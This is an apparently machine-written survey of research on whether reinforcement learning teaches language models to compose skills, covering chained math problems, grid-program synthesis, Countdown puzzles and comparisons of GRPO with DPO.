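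Outside invented tasks, nobody can list a model's basic skills so neatly, but researchers can still write problems that force it to combine the skills it has. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this by chaining ordinary mathematics problems. In one example, the first problem asks which values of $n$ satisfy $|2n-7|=3$, and the combined problem defines X as the sum of the solutions, which is 7. The second problem asks the model to simplify an expression that contains the number 1. The combined version replaces that 1 with Y and adds that Y is 6 less than X. The final answer is unchanged, but the model can't reach it reliably without solving the first problem, so rewarding the final answer also tests an intermediate result.

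The practical reason for chaining problems was to get more use out of a fixed set. During RL training on 12,000 problems, the share that Qwen3-4B-Base solved on every attempt rose from almost nothing to over half within 50 steps, and then to about 75%. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such problems, and chaining makes them hard again. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, chaining cut the share of always-solved problems from 81.5% to 41.4%.

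| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| RL on the original problems | 23.3% | 16.6% |
| RL on chained pairs, same number of problems | 27.3% | 18.8% |
| RL on chained pairs, full set | 30.5% | 20.2% |
| RL on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three | 37.9% | 26.3% |

Problems in AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, are not chained in this way, so the training also helped with ordinary problems. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more, rising from 15.5% to 29.8% on the same average. Gradually adding depth helped the 4-billion-parameter model more than adding further pairs, which fits the idea that each stage builds skills for the next.

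These experiments compare RL runs only with other RL runs, so they don't show whether supervised training on worked solutions to the same chained problems would have done as well. Chained problems are also an easier test than most planning tasks, because the problem text specifies which result feeds into which problem, and a model that can solve both parts only has to carry the number from one to the other.

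## Writing grid programs: a case where reinforcement learning adds no depth

RL taught models new combinations of string functions, grammar rules and facts about fictional people, as long as the models already had the basic skills. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports that RL failed to do this when models wrote short programs that transform grids of numbers. Models whose earlier training had shown only one-step programs did not learn to write two-step programs through RL, and models that could write two-step programs did not learn to write three-step ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from supervised examples, and only from examples that met a strict condition.

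### Programs that are shorter than they look

Each problem gives the model three pairs of grids. The same hidden program turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change. It can use 119 primitives, basic functions that rotate, crop, enlarge or recolor a grid or measure something about it. For example, `hupscale(rot90(I), width(I))` rotates the input grid `I` by a quarter turn and then stretches it horizontally by a factor equal to its original width. That program has depth 2 because one layer of functions feeds another. A checker accepts the model's program only if it produces the right output for all 22 further pairs.

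Here the model has to find the functions to apply, which makes the task more like planning than the string problems, where the functions were given. Qwen3-8B, the main model, could not do the task at all before fine-tuning.

Some programs look deeper than they are. Take a program that flips a grid top to bottom and then left to right:

| Grid | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 | 3 4 |
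| Flipped top to bottom | 3 4 | 1 2 |
| Then flipped left to right | 4 3 | 2 1 |
| Start, turned by 180 degrees | 4 3 | 2 1 |

The two flips always equal a half turn, which is a single primitive in the language. Ma and Anand call such a program structurally reducible. They call a program observationally reducible if it is reducible only on the examples shown. Suppose the hidden program flips a grid left to right and changes every 2 to a 5. On the symmetric row 1 2 1, the flip does nothing, so recoloring alone gives the same result. On the row 1 2 2, the full program gives 5 5 1, but recoloring alone gives 1 5 5.

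To remove both kinds, Ma and Anand blocked 85 pairs of primitives that are known to collapse. They also compared each candidate's outputs on 29 varied grids with those of 587 one-step programs and a large sample of deeper ones. For the prompt, they picked the three grids that ruled out the most one-step programs. In an audit of 500 finished depth-2 programs, two still collapsed.

### What the supervised examples taught

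The supervised training used 450 depth-1 examples and 100 depth-2 examples, each with a program as the answer and no written reasoning. Ma and Anand then measured pass@64 on 500 new depth-2 problems:

| Depth-2 training programs | Grids chosen to rule out one-step programs | Grids chosen without that check |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 18.3% average excludes one of seven training runs, which failed to converge. Including it lowers the average to 16.4%. When Ma and Anand replaced irreducible examples with reducible ones a few at a time, the score fell steadily, to 10.6% with half replaced and 0.9% with all replaced.

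They conclude that examples with a shortcut teach nothing about composition. The test contains no collapsible programs, so the collapsible training examples consist of combinations that never appear in it, which may also help explain the result. A small experiment with ordinary questions supports their conclusion, though more weakly. Qwen3-4B was tested on questions that require facts from two passages. Its word-overlap score was 0.791 after training on 500 questions of that kind, 0.752 after training on 500 supposedly two-passage questions that one passage could answer, and 0.733 after training on plain single-passage questions.

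More irreducible examples helped. With 250 at depth 2, pass@64 reached 33.6%, and the pattern was the same for models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Single attempts succeeded much less often, 2.0% of the time after 100 depth-2 examples and 5.5% after 250.

Supervised training did not carry over well to greater depth either, and helped mainly at the depths its examples covered. A model trained on only 250 depth-2 examples solved 2.2% of depth-3 problems within 64 attempts. Adding 250 depth-3 examples to the original mixture raised the depth-3 solve rate to 9.2%, but the depth-4 rate stayed at 2% to 3%.

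### What RL added

Ma and Anand first tried RL on a model that had seen only depth-1 programs. GRPO left depth-2 pass@64 at 1% or less. They also sampled 512 programs from the starting model for each of 500 depth-2 problems. None of the 256,000 programs was correct, so a reward for correct programs gave GRPO nothing to reinforce at that depth.

Two other problems may have contributed to this failure. The four GRPO runs from this starting point had difficulties such as a learning rate too low to change anything, or so high that the model forgot its depth-1 skills. The model also lacked some atomic skills. Of the 52 primitives in the depth-2 programs, 35 never appeared in depth-1 training, often because they need an argument that only another function can supply. Missing skills probably don't explain the whole failure, since the outermost function was familiar in about 60% of the test problems.

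RL then started from the model trained with 100 depth-2 examples, which had a pass@64 of 20.4%. GRPO trained on 500 problems at each depth from 1 to 5, with 64 attempts per problem. The best checkpoint gained an estimated 2.1 points in pass@64 (95% interval 1.0 to 3.1), based on 512 samples per problem. A less careful estimate had put the gain at 4 points. At 512 attempts there was no detectable gain. PPO did no better, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.75 points at 64 attempts. Starting from the stronger model trained with 250 depth-2 examples, GRPO gained at most 1.2 points, which is within the noise. No run detectably improved results at depth 3 or 4.

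Pass@64 is also the chance that a GRPO group of 64 attempts contains a success, and the model learns nothing from a group without one. At depth 2, where pass@64 is 20%, about four out of five groups contain no success, and at depth 3 about 99 out of 100 contain none. When Ma and Anand ran GRPO on depth-3 problems alone, each batch of 2,048 attempts contained at most one success, and pass@64 went from 1.0% to 1.2%.

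In a run on depth-2 problems alone, single-attempt success rose from 2% to 11%, while pass@64 fell from 24% to 18%. Ma and Anand class this as a failure because the model's output collapsed onto fewer programs, but a user who gets only one attempt would succeed about five times as often.

Sparse rewards are an obvious suspect, so they tried two denser ones:

- **Credit for a correct part.** A wrong program earned 0.3 if some part of it matched an intermediate result of the reference program. If the reference were the rotate-and-stretch program above, a wrong program that correctly rotated the grid before doing something else would qualify. The share of attempts that earned this credit doubled from 18% to 36%, but depth-2 pass@64 changed by only 0.6 points, again within the noise.
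- **Credit for matching outputs.** A wrong program earned up to 0.3 according to how many of the hidden pairs it got right. One-step programs fell from 79% of the failed attempts to none, so the model did learn to write deeper programs. They were still wrong, and pass@64 ended at 20.2%.

The partial rewards changed what the model tried but did not help it finish. After depth-1 training, the model gave each token of the reference programs an average probability of about 3%. Training on 100 depth-2 examples raised this average to 59%. At 59%, the model would produce a given ten-token program about once in 200 attempts, while at 3% it would practically never do so. GRPO changed this average by one percentage point or less from either starting point.

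### Sharpening or creating abilities

These results are relevant to a wider dispute over whether RL mostly sharpens a model, concentrating probability on answers it could already sample, or can create abilities that the starting model lacked.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. With one attempt per problem, the RL models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version within 128 attempts.

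Pass@k at large $k$ became the usual test because the two accounts make different predictions there. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose RL raises $p$ from 1% to 30%. The RL model leads by 29 points on one attempt, but with 512 attempts the starting model succeeds 99.4% of the time and the lead shrinks to about 0.6 points. If $p$ had started at one in a million, the starting model would succeed only 0.05% of the time with 512 attempts, and the lead would remain. By this test, Ma and Anand's GRPO models look sharpened.

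One weakness of the test is that a language model gives some probability to nearly every string, so whether it "could already sample" one depends on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with enough attempts, and they kept to realistic numbers, such as 128 or 1,024.

Lucky guesses are a more practical problem. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that large sampling budgets produce accidental successes when there are few possible answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. In the much smaller AIME sample, five of six problems had sound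 solutions. Lucky guesses are unlikely to pass programming tests or match Ma and Anand's 22 hidden grid pairs.

Averages can also hide gains on some problems and losses on others. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. A model that lost some problems because its answers became less varied, and gained a few that were new to it, could produce the same figures. *KARL* (2026) avoided this ambiguity by tracking individual problems for agents that began as the open model GLM 4.5 Air. Some training problems with no success in 16 attempts became solvable after RL, and the trained model's best of two attempts beat the original's best of 16. But 16 failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter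 model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and found that the model from before RL solved all of them within 64 attempts.

Whether RL sharpens existing abilities or creates new ones may depend on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL after SFT on the same questions improved only the first attempt, while RL applied directly to the pretrained model also raised pass@32. The proposed reason is that SFT had already shown the model the solutions, which left RL little to discover. The RL objective also matters. The new objective in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), unlike GRPO, usually raised pass@k above the starting model's, even at very large $k$. However, the paper's best evidence for new abilities is thin, because it comes from three AIME problems that only the new model solved.

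*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a theoretical result that methods of this family cannot make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer, which limits claims that RL creates new abilities. RL could still produce new abilities, since training on problems the model sometimes solves can change how it handles others, as it did with the string functions. Direct training has no such limit. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's outputs raised pass@k at large $k$, as Ma and Anand's depth-2 examples did.

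### Practice on parts and practice on wholes

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) appears to support Ma and Anand. Sun and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two mathematical skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. For example, they trained it to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial, then asked it for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. RL worked well on single skills, and raised the score on one of them, a geometry task about rotated polygons, by nearly 70 points from 13%. On most combinations it added 6 points or less, and on the common-divisor problem it added nothing. Two pairs of closely related skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, but the gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced either skill with a similar one.

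They also tested problems that the familiar method can't solve, so the model has to find another. After RL, accuracy was often still zero. On one set of problems, about matrix rank, the model scored 70% before RL and 30 points lower after it.

But OMEGA's compositional test gives little evidence about RL on composed problems, because the model never trained on any. He et al., whose data-structure models needed practice on whole sequences, saw the same pattern in a pilot study of tool use. A model trained on requests that need one function call did poorly on requests that need several, while a model trained on requests that need several did well on both.

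In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model with SFT on chains of three string functions with written reasoning, then ran 300 steps of RL on either single functions or chains of three. On unseen chains of four, accuracy was 4.8% before RL, 14.8% after RL on single functions and 42.6% after RL on chains of three.

Their theory gives a condition for RL to help. Suppose that a particular step, such as feeding one function's result into another, appears in a share $q$ of the attempts. Let $\Delta$ be how much more often attempts succeed with the step than without it. Then the step's share among successful attempts exceeds $q$ by

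$$\frac{q(1-q)\,\Delta}{\Pr(\text{success})}$$

For example, if 10% of attempts contain the step, and half of those succeed compared with 10% of the others, the overall success rate is 14%. The step then appears in 36% of the successes, so training on them makes it more common. If the step never appears, $q$ is zero and training on the successes can't make it more common. Ma and Anand's depth-1 model seems never to have produced the step.

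Kong and colleagues also varied the overlap between SFT and RL training. RL improved performance on unseen combinations least when SFT had already covered all of RL's combinations, and most when they shared none. This fits the finding in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, but overlap is unlikely to explain Ma and Anand's result. Their GRPO runs used 500 depth-2 problems and SFT used only 100, so at least four fifths of the GRPO problems were new.

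*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a result that conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues'. The paper trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 11 and random symbols stand for the numbers. Some problems give a starting number and a list of steps, and others give the steps and the result and ask for the starting number. Suppose adding 3 to an unknown number and then multiplying by 4 gives 6. Working backward, the model multiplies 6 by 3 to get 7, then subtracts 3 to reach 4. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4 because 4 × 3 = 12, which wraps to 1. Working forward, the model builds the equation $4x + 1 = 6$ and solves it.

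The SFT problems had two to five steps, and the test problems had six to nine:

| Methods shown in SFT | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Through RL, the model trained on both methods learned to match the method to the problem. RL also made the backward method more reliable on long problems, but it never produced a method that was missing from the SFT data.

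Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained whole problems, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. RL on chains of three to five problems brought large gains if SFT had included chains of two, but none otherwise, even though the model could solve the separate parts. They say this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had seen no nested functions in its supervised stage and still learned to nest them.

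### Why the results differ

| Study | Composed examples before RL | Written reasoning | Does the problem name the operations? | Effect of RL on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | From 1% to about 15% at depth 4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | From 24% to 51% on unseen relations |
| Kong and colleagues | Depth 3 | Yes | Yes | From 4.8% to 42.6% at depth 4 |
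| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two parts | Yes | Yes | Large gain on 3 to 5 parts |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | No gain |
| Ma and Anand | None | No | No | No gain |
| Ma and Anand | 100 at depth 2 | No | No | About 2 points at pass@64 |

Using composed examples before RL does not distinguish the studies that succeeded from those that failed. Yuan et al. and Cheng et al. used no such examples and saw large gains, while Ma and Anand used 100 and saw almost no gain.

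The success rate at the start of RL explains more. Cheng and colleagues' model already solved 35% of the composed questions on familiar paths. Ma and Anand's depth-1 model solved none of the depth-2 problems, and their depth-2 model almost never solved a depth-3 problem. A low starting rate might also explain the failure that Krishnamurthy and colleagues report. Their RL problems had at least three parts from the start and GRPO used only eight attempts at each, whereas Yuan and colleagues began with two-part problems and used 16 attempts. If so, RL can work without composed examples if the model has some other way to produce a few correct compositions.

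The size of the search probably helps explain why GRPO did so little for Ma and Anand's depth-2 model. The starting rate does not explain it, since about a fifth of the model's groups had successes. In the string task, RL mostly taught the model to follow the nesting and work from the inside out. That habit helps with every problem, so the model can learn a lot from a few successes. A grid problem requires the model to pick the right functions from thousands of combinations, and learning that one pair fits one problem helps little with the next. After 250 examples, the model solved 69% of the problems whose outermost function was `canvas` and none of those with `crop`, although it had seen about a dozen training examples of each. Ma and Anand's filter alone stores 33,000 depth-2 programs, and 512 random picks from that list would find a particular one about 1.5% of the time.

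Written reasoning could shrink the search, because a model could try a function on a grid, notice a mismatch and try another. Ma and Anand tested a limited form of this by adding short, template-generated explanations to the supervised examples, and depth-2 pass@64 fell from 20.4% to about 12.5%. The explanations often described the grids incorrectly or named functions that the program didn't use. With 250 depth-2 examples, the models trained on explanations reached 23.0% and 25.6%. GRPO added 3 to 4 points at its best checkpoints, but they were still below the 32.8% of a model trained on the same number of examples without explanations. The templates describe only a finished solution, never a wrong guess and a recovery. Ma and Anand also switched on Qwen3's own reasoning mode in one GRPO run, but the supervised stage had taught the model to answer directly, and it still wrote about 20 tokens.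 They did not test long reasoning with trial and error on this task.

The starting success rate is therefore probably why RL found nothing from the depth-1 model, and the main reason depth 3 never improved. The need to search and the absence of real reasoning are both plausible explanations for the weak gains at depth 2. The studies cannot separate them because every study with written reasoning also named the operations in the problem. Two experiments could help. One would remove the search by giving the model the grid program and asking only for the output. The other would add search to Yuan and colleagues' task by showing the model input and output strings and asking which functions produced them. Ma and Anand also list longer training, exploration bonuses, learned process rewards and a gradual increase in depth as untested. Their RL runs used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and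 they did the main runs only once.

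## The Countdown number game and the comparison with preference training

The string-function and data-structure experiments measured composition mainly by depth, making problems harder by adding operations in a row. A model can succeed on longer chains by repeating a familiar procedure more often. The number game Countdown lets researchers separate this from real recombination, because puzzles with the same number of operations can combine them in different ways. Researchers have also trained small models on Countdown with supervised, preference and RL methods, so it offers some evidence on how RL compares with preference training.

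### One puzzle, two trees

A player receives a few numbers and a target, and has to reach the target by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using every number once. With the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the target 12, two of the solutions are (2 + 4) × (5 − 3) and 4 ÷ (2 − 5 ÷ 3). Each forms a tree with the numbers at the tips:

```
     balanced                right-heavy

        ×                        ÷
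      /   \                    /   \
     +     −                  4     −
    / \   / \                      / \
   2   4 5   3                    2   ÷
                                     / \
                                    5   3
```

Both trees use the same four numbers, and each has three operations. In the balanced tree, the last step multiplies the results of two small problems, 6 and 2. In the right-heavy tree, the last step divides 4 by the result of the other two operations. In order, the steps are 5 ÷ 3 = 5/3, 2 − 5/3 = 1/3, and 4 ÷ (1/3) = 12.

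The difference matters to anyone who writes the solution from left to right. After "(2 + 4) ×", the writer must make 2 from 5 and 3, which can produce only six results. After "4 ÷", the writer must make one third from 2, 3 and 5, which allow up to 108 expressions.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, classified solutions by these shapes. They replaced the numbers with letters, so the right-heavy solution above became A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), and merged expressions that amount to the same calculation, such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B). That left 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four and 558 for five. A pattern's shape depends on how many numbers are on each side of the top operation, the one done last. With four numbers, two and two is balanced, three and one is left-heavy, and one and three is right-heavy. Because order doesn't matter in sums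 and products, Park and colleagues always put the part with more numbers first, so only subtractions and divisions can be right-heavy.

Park and colleagues also built their own puzzles, because the usual method produces mostly easy ones. It generates random expressions and keeps those whose result is a whole number from 1 to 99. About half of random sums and differences pass this filter, compared with about 5% of products and quotients. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles from an existing dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns for three and four numbers never appeared. The researchers instead chose a pattern first and then drew numbers that fit it, making up to 4,000 puzzles per pattern. They kept ten puzzles per pattern for testing.

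### Longer puzzles and harder shapes

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by GRPO on three- and four-number puzzles, with no supervised stage. An answer earned 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 if the expression was correct. The two smaller models often learned to earn only the format reward and stopped writing out any reasoning. Sampling more attempts per puzzle at the start of training, 16 for the smallest model, helped them overcome this. Still, only two of three runs succeeded at each of the smaller sizes, and the averages exclude the failed runs.

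| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, pass@32 | 42% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| After RL, pass@32 | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| After RL, single attempt | 100% | 82% | 36% | 10% |
| After SFT, pass@32 | 92% | 82% | 33% | Not reported |

What the model learned through RL carried over to longer puzzles, though the model became much less reliable with each added number. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@32 of 75% on five numbers at its best checkpoint, but the score fell to 61% by the end of training.

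The SFT row is a weak comparison because the training examples contained only the final expression, while the RL model could try out combinations in writing. Park and colleagues also trained a model on examples that showed several wrong guesses before the right answer, but they chose the guesses at random, and pass@32 on four numbers dropped to 25%. They offer these scores only as a reference point.

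The researchers mainly studied the order in which the model learned the patterns. For each pattern they calculated precision, the share of final answers using that pattern that were correct. With RL, the model mastered balanced patterns first, then left-heavy ones, and right-heavy ones last. The same order appeared on five-number puzzles, which were not in the training set. The table gives the average precision on four-number puzzles.

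| Top operation and shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |
| Division, balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division, left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division, right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Balanced patterns do best at every model size. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns is much less certain. It is wide in the smallest model, only one or two points in the middle one, and reversed for subtraction in the largest. These are averages over two or three runs, and some of the right-heavy figures vary by more than 10 points between runs.

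Park and colleagues attribute the fragility of right-heavy trees to what they call a lookahead bottleneck, in which the model has to write "4 ÷" before it has worked out the three-number expression that makes the division useful. This explanation assumes that the model mostly proposes whole expressions from left to right. But the model writes its reasoning before it answers, so in principle it could start with 5 ÷ 3 and build outwards.

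To test the explanation, they retrained the 3-billion-parameter model to write solutions as function calls, so the right-heavy solution became `div(4, sub(2, div(5, 3)))`. In this notation the operation comes before both its parts, so a left-heavy expression needs just as much lookahead as a right-heavy one. The difference between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns mostly disappeared, while balanced ones remained easier. That fits the explanation, although this model had only a small gap at the end of ordinary training.

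SFT produced a different order. On four-number puzzles, the model learned right-heavy patterns first and balanced ones last. However, no pattern reached the 80% precision threshold that Park and colleagues used for RL, and they ran SFT only once. A plausible reason for the difference is that SFT shows the model a correct answer for every pattern about equally often. RL can only reinforce patterns that the model finds, so it begins with the ones that are easiest to find.

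An easier training set can also do worse. All three runs on three-number puzzles alone failed to get beyond the formatting reward, and so did all three runs that left out the right-heavy subtractions and divisions. All three runs on four-number puzzles alone succeeded. Park and colleagues think that the small model needs hard and varied puzzles before reasoning brings more reward than the formatting shortcut.

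They also looked for the same preference in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. Among proofs that split a problem into two parts, 35% of those in its SFT data were right-heavy, compared with 29% of those the final model wrote for problems from the same data. The pre-RL model was not available, so the shift could have come from SFT.

### Shapes missing from training

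A five-number puzzle is both longer and more varied than a four-number one, so success on it doesn't show whether the model has recombined its skills. Park and colleagues therefore removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from training, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or turn into it after one step. For example, (A + B) ÷ C + D becomes A ÷ B + C once the sum is known. The test puzzles were no larger than the training puzzles, so repeating a known procedure more times would not help.

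They then sampled 1,024 answers per test puzzle from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, before and after RL. With ten puzzles per pattern, that makes 10,240 attempts for each. The table shows how often the model solved the puzzle with the missing pattern:

| Missing pattern | Shape | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ÷ B + C | Three numbers | 1.2% | 55% |
| A ÷ B + C ÷ D | Balanced | 0.2% | 70% |
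| A × B + C ÷ D | Balanced | 0.3% | 64% |
| A − B ÷ C − D | Right-heavy | 0.3% | 50% |
| A ÷ (B ÷ C + D) | Right-heavy | 0% | 4% |
| (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D | Left-heavy | 0% | 0.2% |

Before RL, the model wrote 1,335 expressions of the form A ÷ B + C, but only 127 of them solved a puzzle built on that pattern. After RL, 5,631 of 5,705 did. RL taught the model when to use the pattern, even though none of the training puzzles required it.

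Transfer was uneven across the 14 missing four-number patterns. Three reached about 50% or more, and the other 11 stayed below 15%. The two balanced patterns did best. The only right-heavy pattern that did well was A − B ÷ C − D. Park and colleagues classify it as right-heavy because they treat it as A − (B ÷ C + D), but the model can write it from left to right without planning the brackets. A puzzle may also have a solution that follows another pattern, so a low figure doesn't prove that the model failed to solve the puzzles.

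This tests recombination better than an increase in depth alone, such as Yuan and colleagues' move from two to four nested string functions. It also bears on the dispute over sharpening, because three of the missing patterns had no correct uses in 10,240 attempts before RL and had 21, 438 and 619 afterwards. The model already knew the operations and could write the patterns, so RL taught it to match the patterns to puzzles.

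### RL and preference training on the same task

The direct comparisons on Countdown are small. In *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown*, a student report for a Stanford course, Li trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT, preference training and RL. The preference method was IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the better and the worse answer, whereas DPO keeps widening the margin. The preference pairs came from an existing dataset.

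The RL method was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which calculates each attempt's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. If one of eight attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1/7.

| Stage | Single attempt | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.75% | 64% |
| Then IPO | 35.25% | 72% |
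| Then RLOO | 47.75% | 70% |

RLOO added 12.5 points on single attempts and IPO added 1.5, even though Li had tried several IPO settings and kept the one that scored best on the test puzzles. However, Li ran each stage only once, and the test had only 50 puzzles, so the 8-point gain in pass@8 after IPO amounts to four puzzles. RLOO also started from the IPO model, so the two methods were not compared from the same starting point. Other projects from the course used the same base model on Countdown, and RLOO did not outperform preference training in every one.

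*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) points to a weakness of training on fixed data. In its experiment, a Qwen2.5-0.5B model went through a short SFT stage and then DPO on a fixed set of saved Countdown attempts, but it failed to maintain its initial performance. The paper's own method, which controls how strongly training pushes the model away from old failures, performed best.

Outside Countdown, the strongest comparison on plans remains the Blocksworld experiment of Qi and colleagues, in which GRPO clearly beat DPO.

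Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite result in a planning study, *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*. They used CrafText, a simulated world in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct turns an instruction such as "craft an iron pickaxe" into a list of subtasks, and a separate, much smaller network carries them out. Because chance plays a large part in this world, the researchers run each plan many times to estimate its success rate. They then train the planner with DPO on pairs of better and worse plans.

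When Volovikova and colleagues replaced DPO with GRPO, the agent's success rate on the validation instructions was 0.18, compared with 0.21 for DPO and 0.11 for the original planner. The agent left 175 instructions unsolved with GRPO, 166 with DPO and 234 with the original planner. The researchers attribute the difference to the planner's task, which is to rank several plans for the same instruction. Reward size varies a lot between instructions, so they consider it a worse training signal than a plain comparison of plans.

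That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO also compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose two plans for an easy instruction succeed 86% and 68% of the time, and two for a hard one succeed 20% and 2% of the time. GRPO subtracts the average for each instruction, so in both cases the better plan gets +0.09 and the worse one −0.09. The three-point gap is also small, and the comparison includes no measure of variation across training runs. The result shows that DPO can match GRPO on a planning task, but it is weak evidence that DPO is better.

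### GRPO as a set of pairwise preferences

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, proved that GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward is a weighted form of preference learning. Take $G$ attempts at a problem, of which $k$ are correct, and pair every correct attempt $y^+$ with every wrong one $y^-$. The GRPO update is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{y^+,\,y^-}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\Big]$$

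This is Bay and Yearick's formula, with the difference between two averages rewritten as an average over pairs. The DPO update contains the same bracketed term but weights each pair by $\beta(1-P)$, where $P$ is the model's implied probability that the better answer is preferred.

With one correct attempt in a group of four, GRPO forms three pairs with equal weights that sum to $\sqrt{3}/4 \approx 0.43$. DPO gives a pair a weight of $0.5\beta$ at the start, when $P$ is one half, and $0.01\beta$ once $P$ reaches 99%. So DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already separates, while GRPO's weights depend on how many attempts in the group succeeded.

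The theorem assumes no clipping and at least one success and one failure in the group. Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO follows the same direction as GRPO without the repeated sampling. That goes too far, because although each pair pushes the model in the same direction under both methods, different weights on the pairs can change the direction of the sum. The theorem also concerns only one update on one set of pairs, so it doesn't make pairs from an old model equivalent to pairs from the current one.

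In fact, Truong and colleagues did sample afresh. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the planner in a system that searches the web and runs code, drew four attempts per question from the current model, and paired the best with the worst. This makes their experiment a useful test of the loss, since both methods learned from new attempts:

| Training of the planner | GAIA (multi-step tasks with tools) | AIME 2024 |
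|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| SFT | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| Flow-GRPO | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| DPO on whole attempts and matched steps | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, with more weight on hard pairs | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO for attempts that involve several rounds of planning and tool use. Plain DPO scored at least 10 points lower on both tests. One possible reason is that DPO kept only one pair per question and discarded the other two attempts. DPO did better than Flow-GRPO when Truong and colleagues also compared similar steps from the good and the bad attempt, which gave the model some indication of where the bad one went wrong. This full method also beat Flow-GRPO by 65% to 53% on the Game of 24, a form of Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target. The planner could run Python there, so the result is weak evidence about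 its own arithmetic.

### When fresh attempts matter more than the loss

If the same pair has much the same effect on the model under either method, a large part of RL's advantage should depend on where the pairs come from. Fresh attempts should matter most when training changes the model a lot. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved almost no four-number puzzles, and after RL it solved 82% on a single attempt. Pairs collected at the start would have included very few successes, and the failures would have been mostly random guesses. The model could not have learned much from them about its later mistakes, such as misusing a right-heavy pattern.

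The way DPO weights pairs adds to the problem. Once the model reliably prefers its old successes to its old failures, it learns almost nothing more from a fixed set of pairs, even if its new attempts still fail. Qi and colleagues' DPO model eventually got worse as its fixed set grew, which suggests that more data of the same kind can't replace newer data.

New attempts matter less when the model chooses from a limited pool of plans that stays relevant. In the CrafText study, the language model generated the candidate plans in the first round, and later rounds mainly rescored and filtered them. Testing how well each plan worked took the most resources. Such a planner needs reliable comparisons more than new plans, which may explain DPO's small lead better than differences in reward size do. *MPO* (2025) also trained a planner on ranked samples of its own plans, using DPO because it is stable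 and requires few resources.

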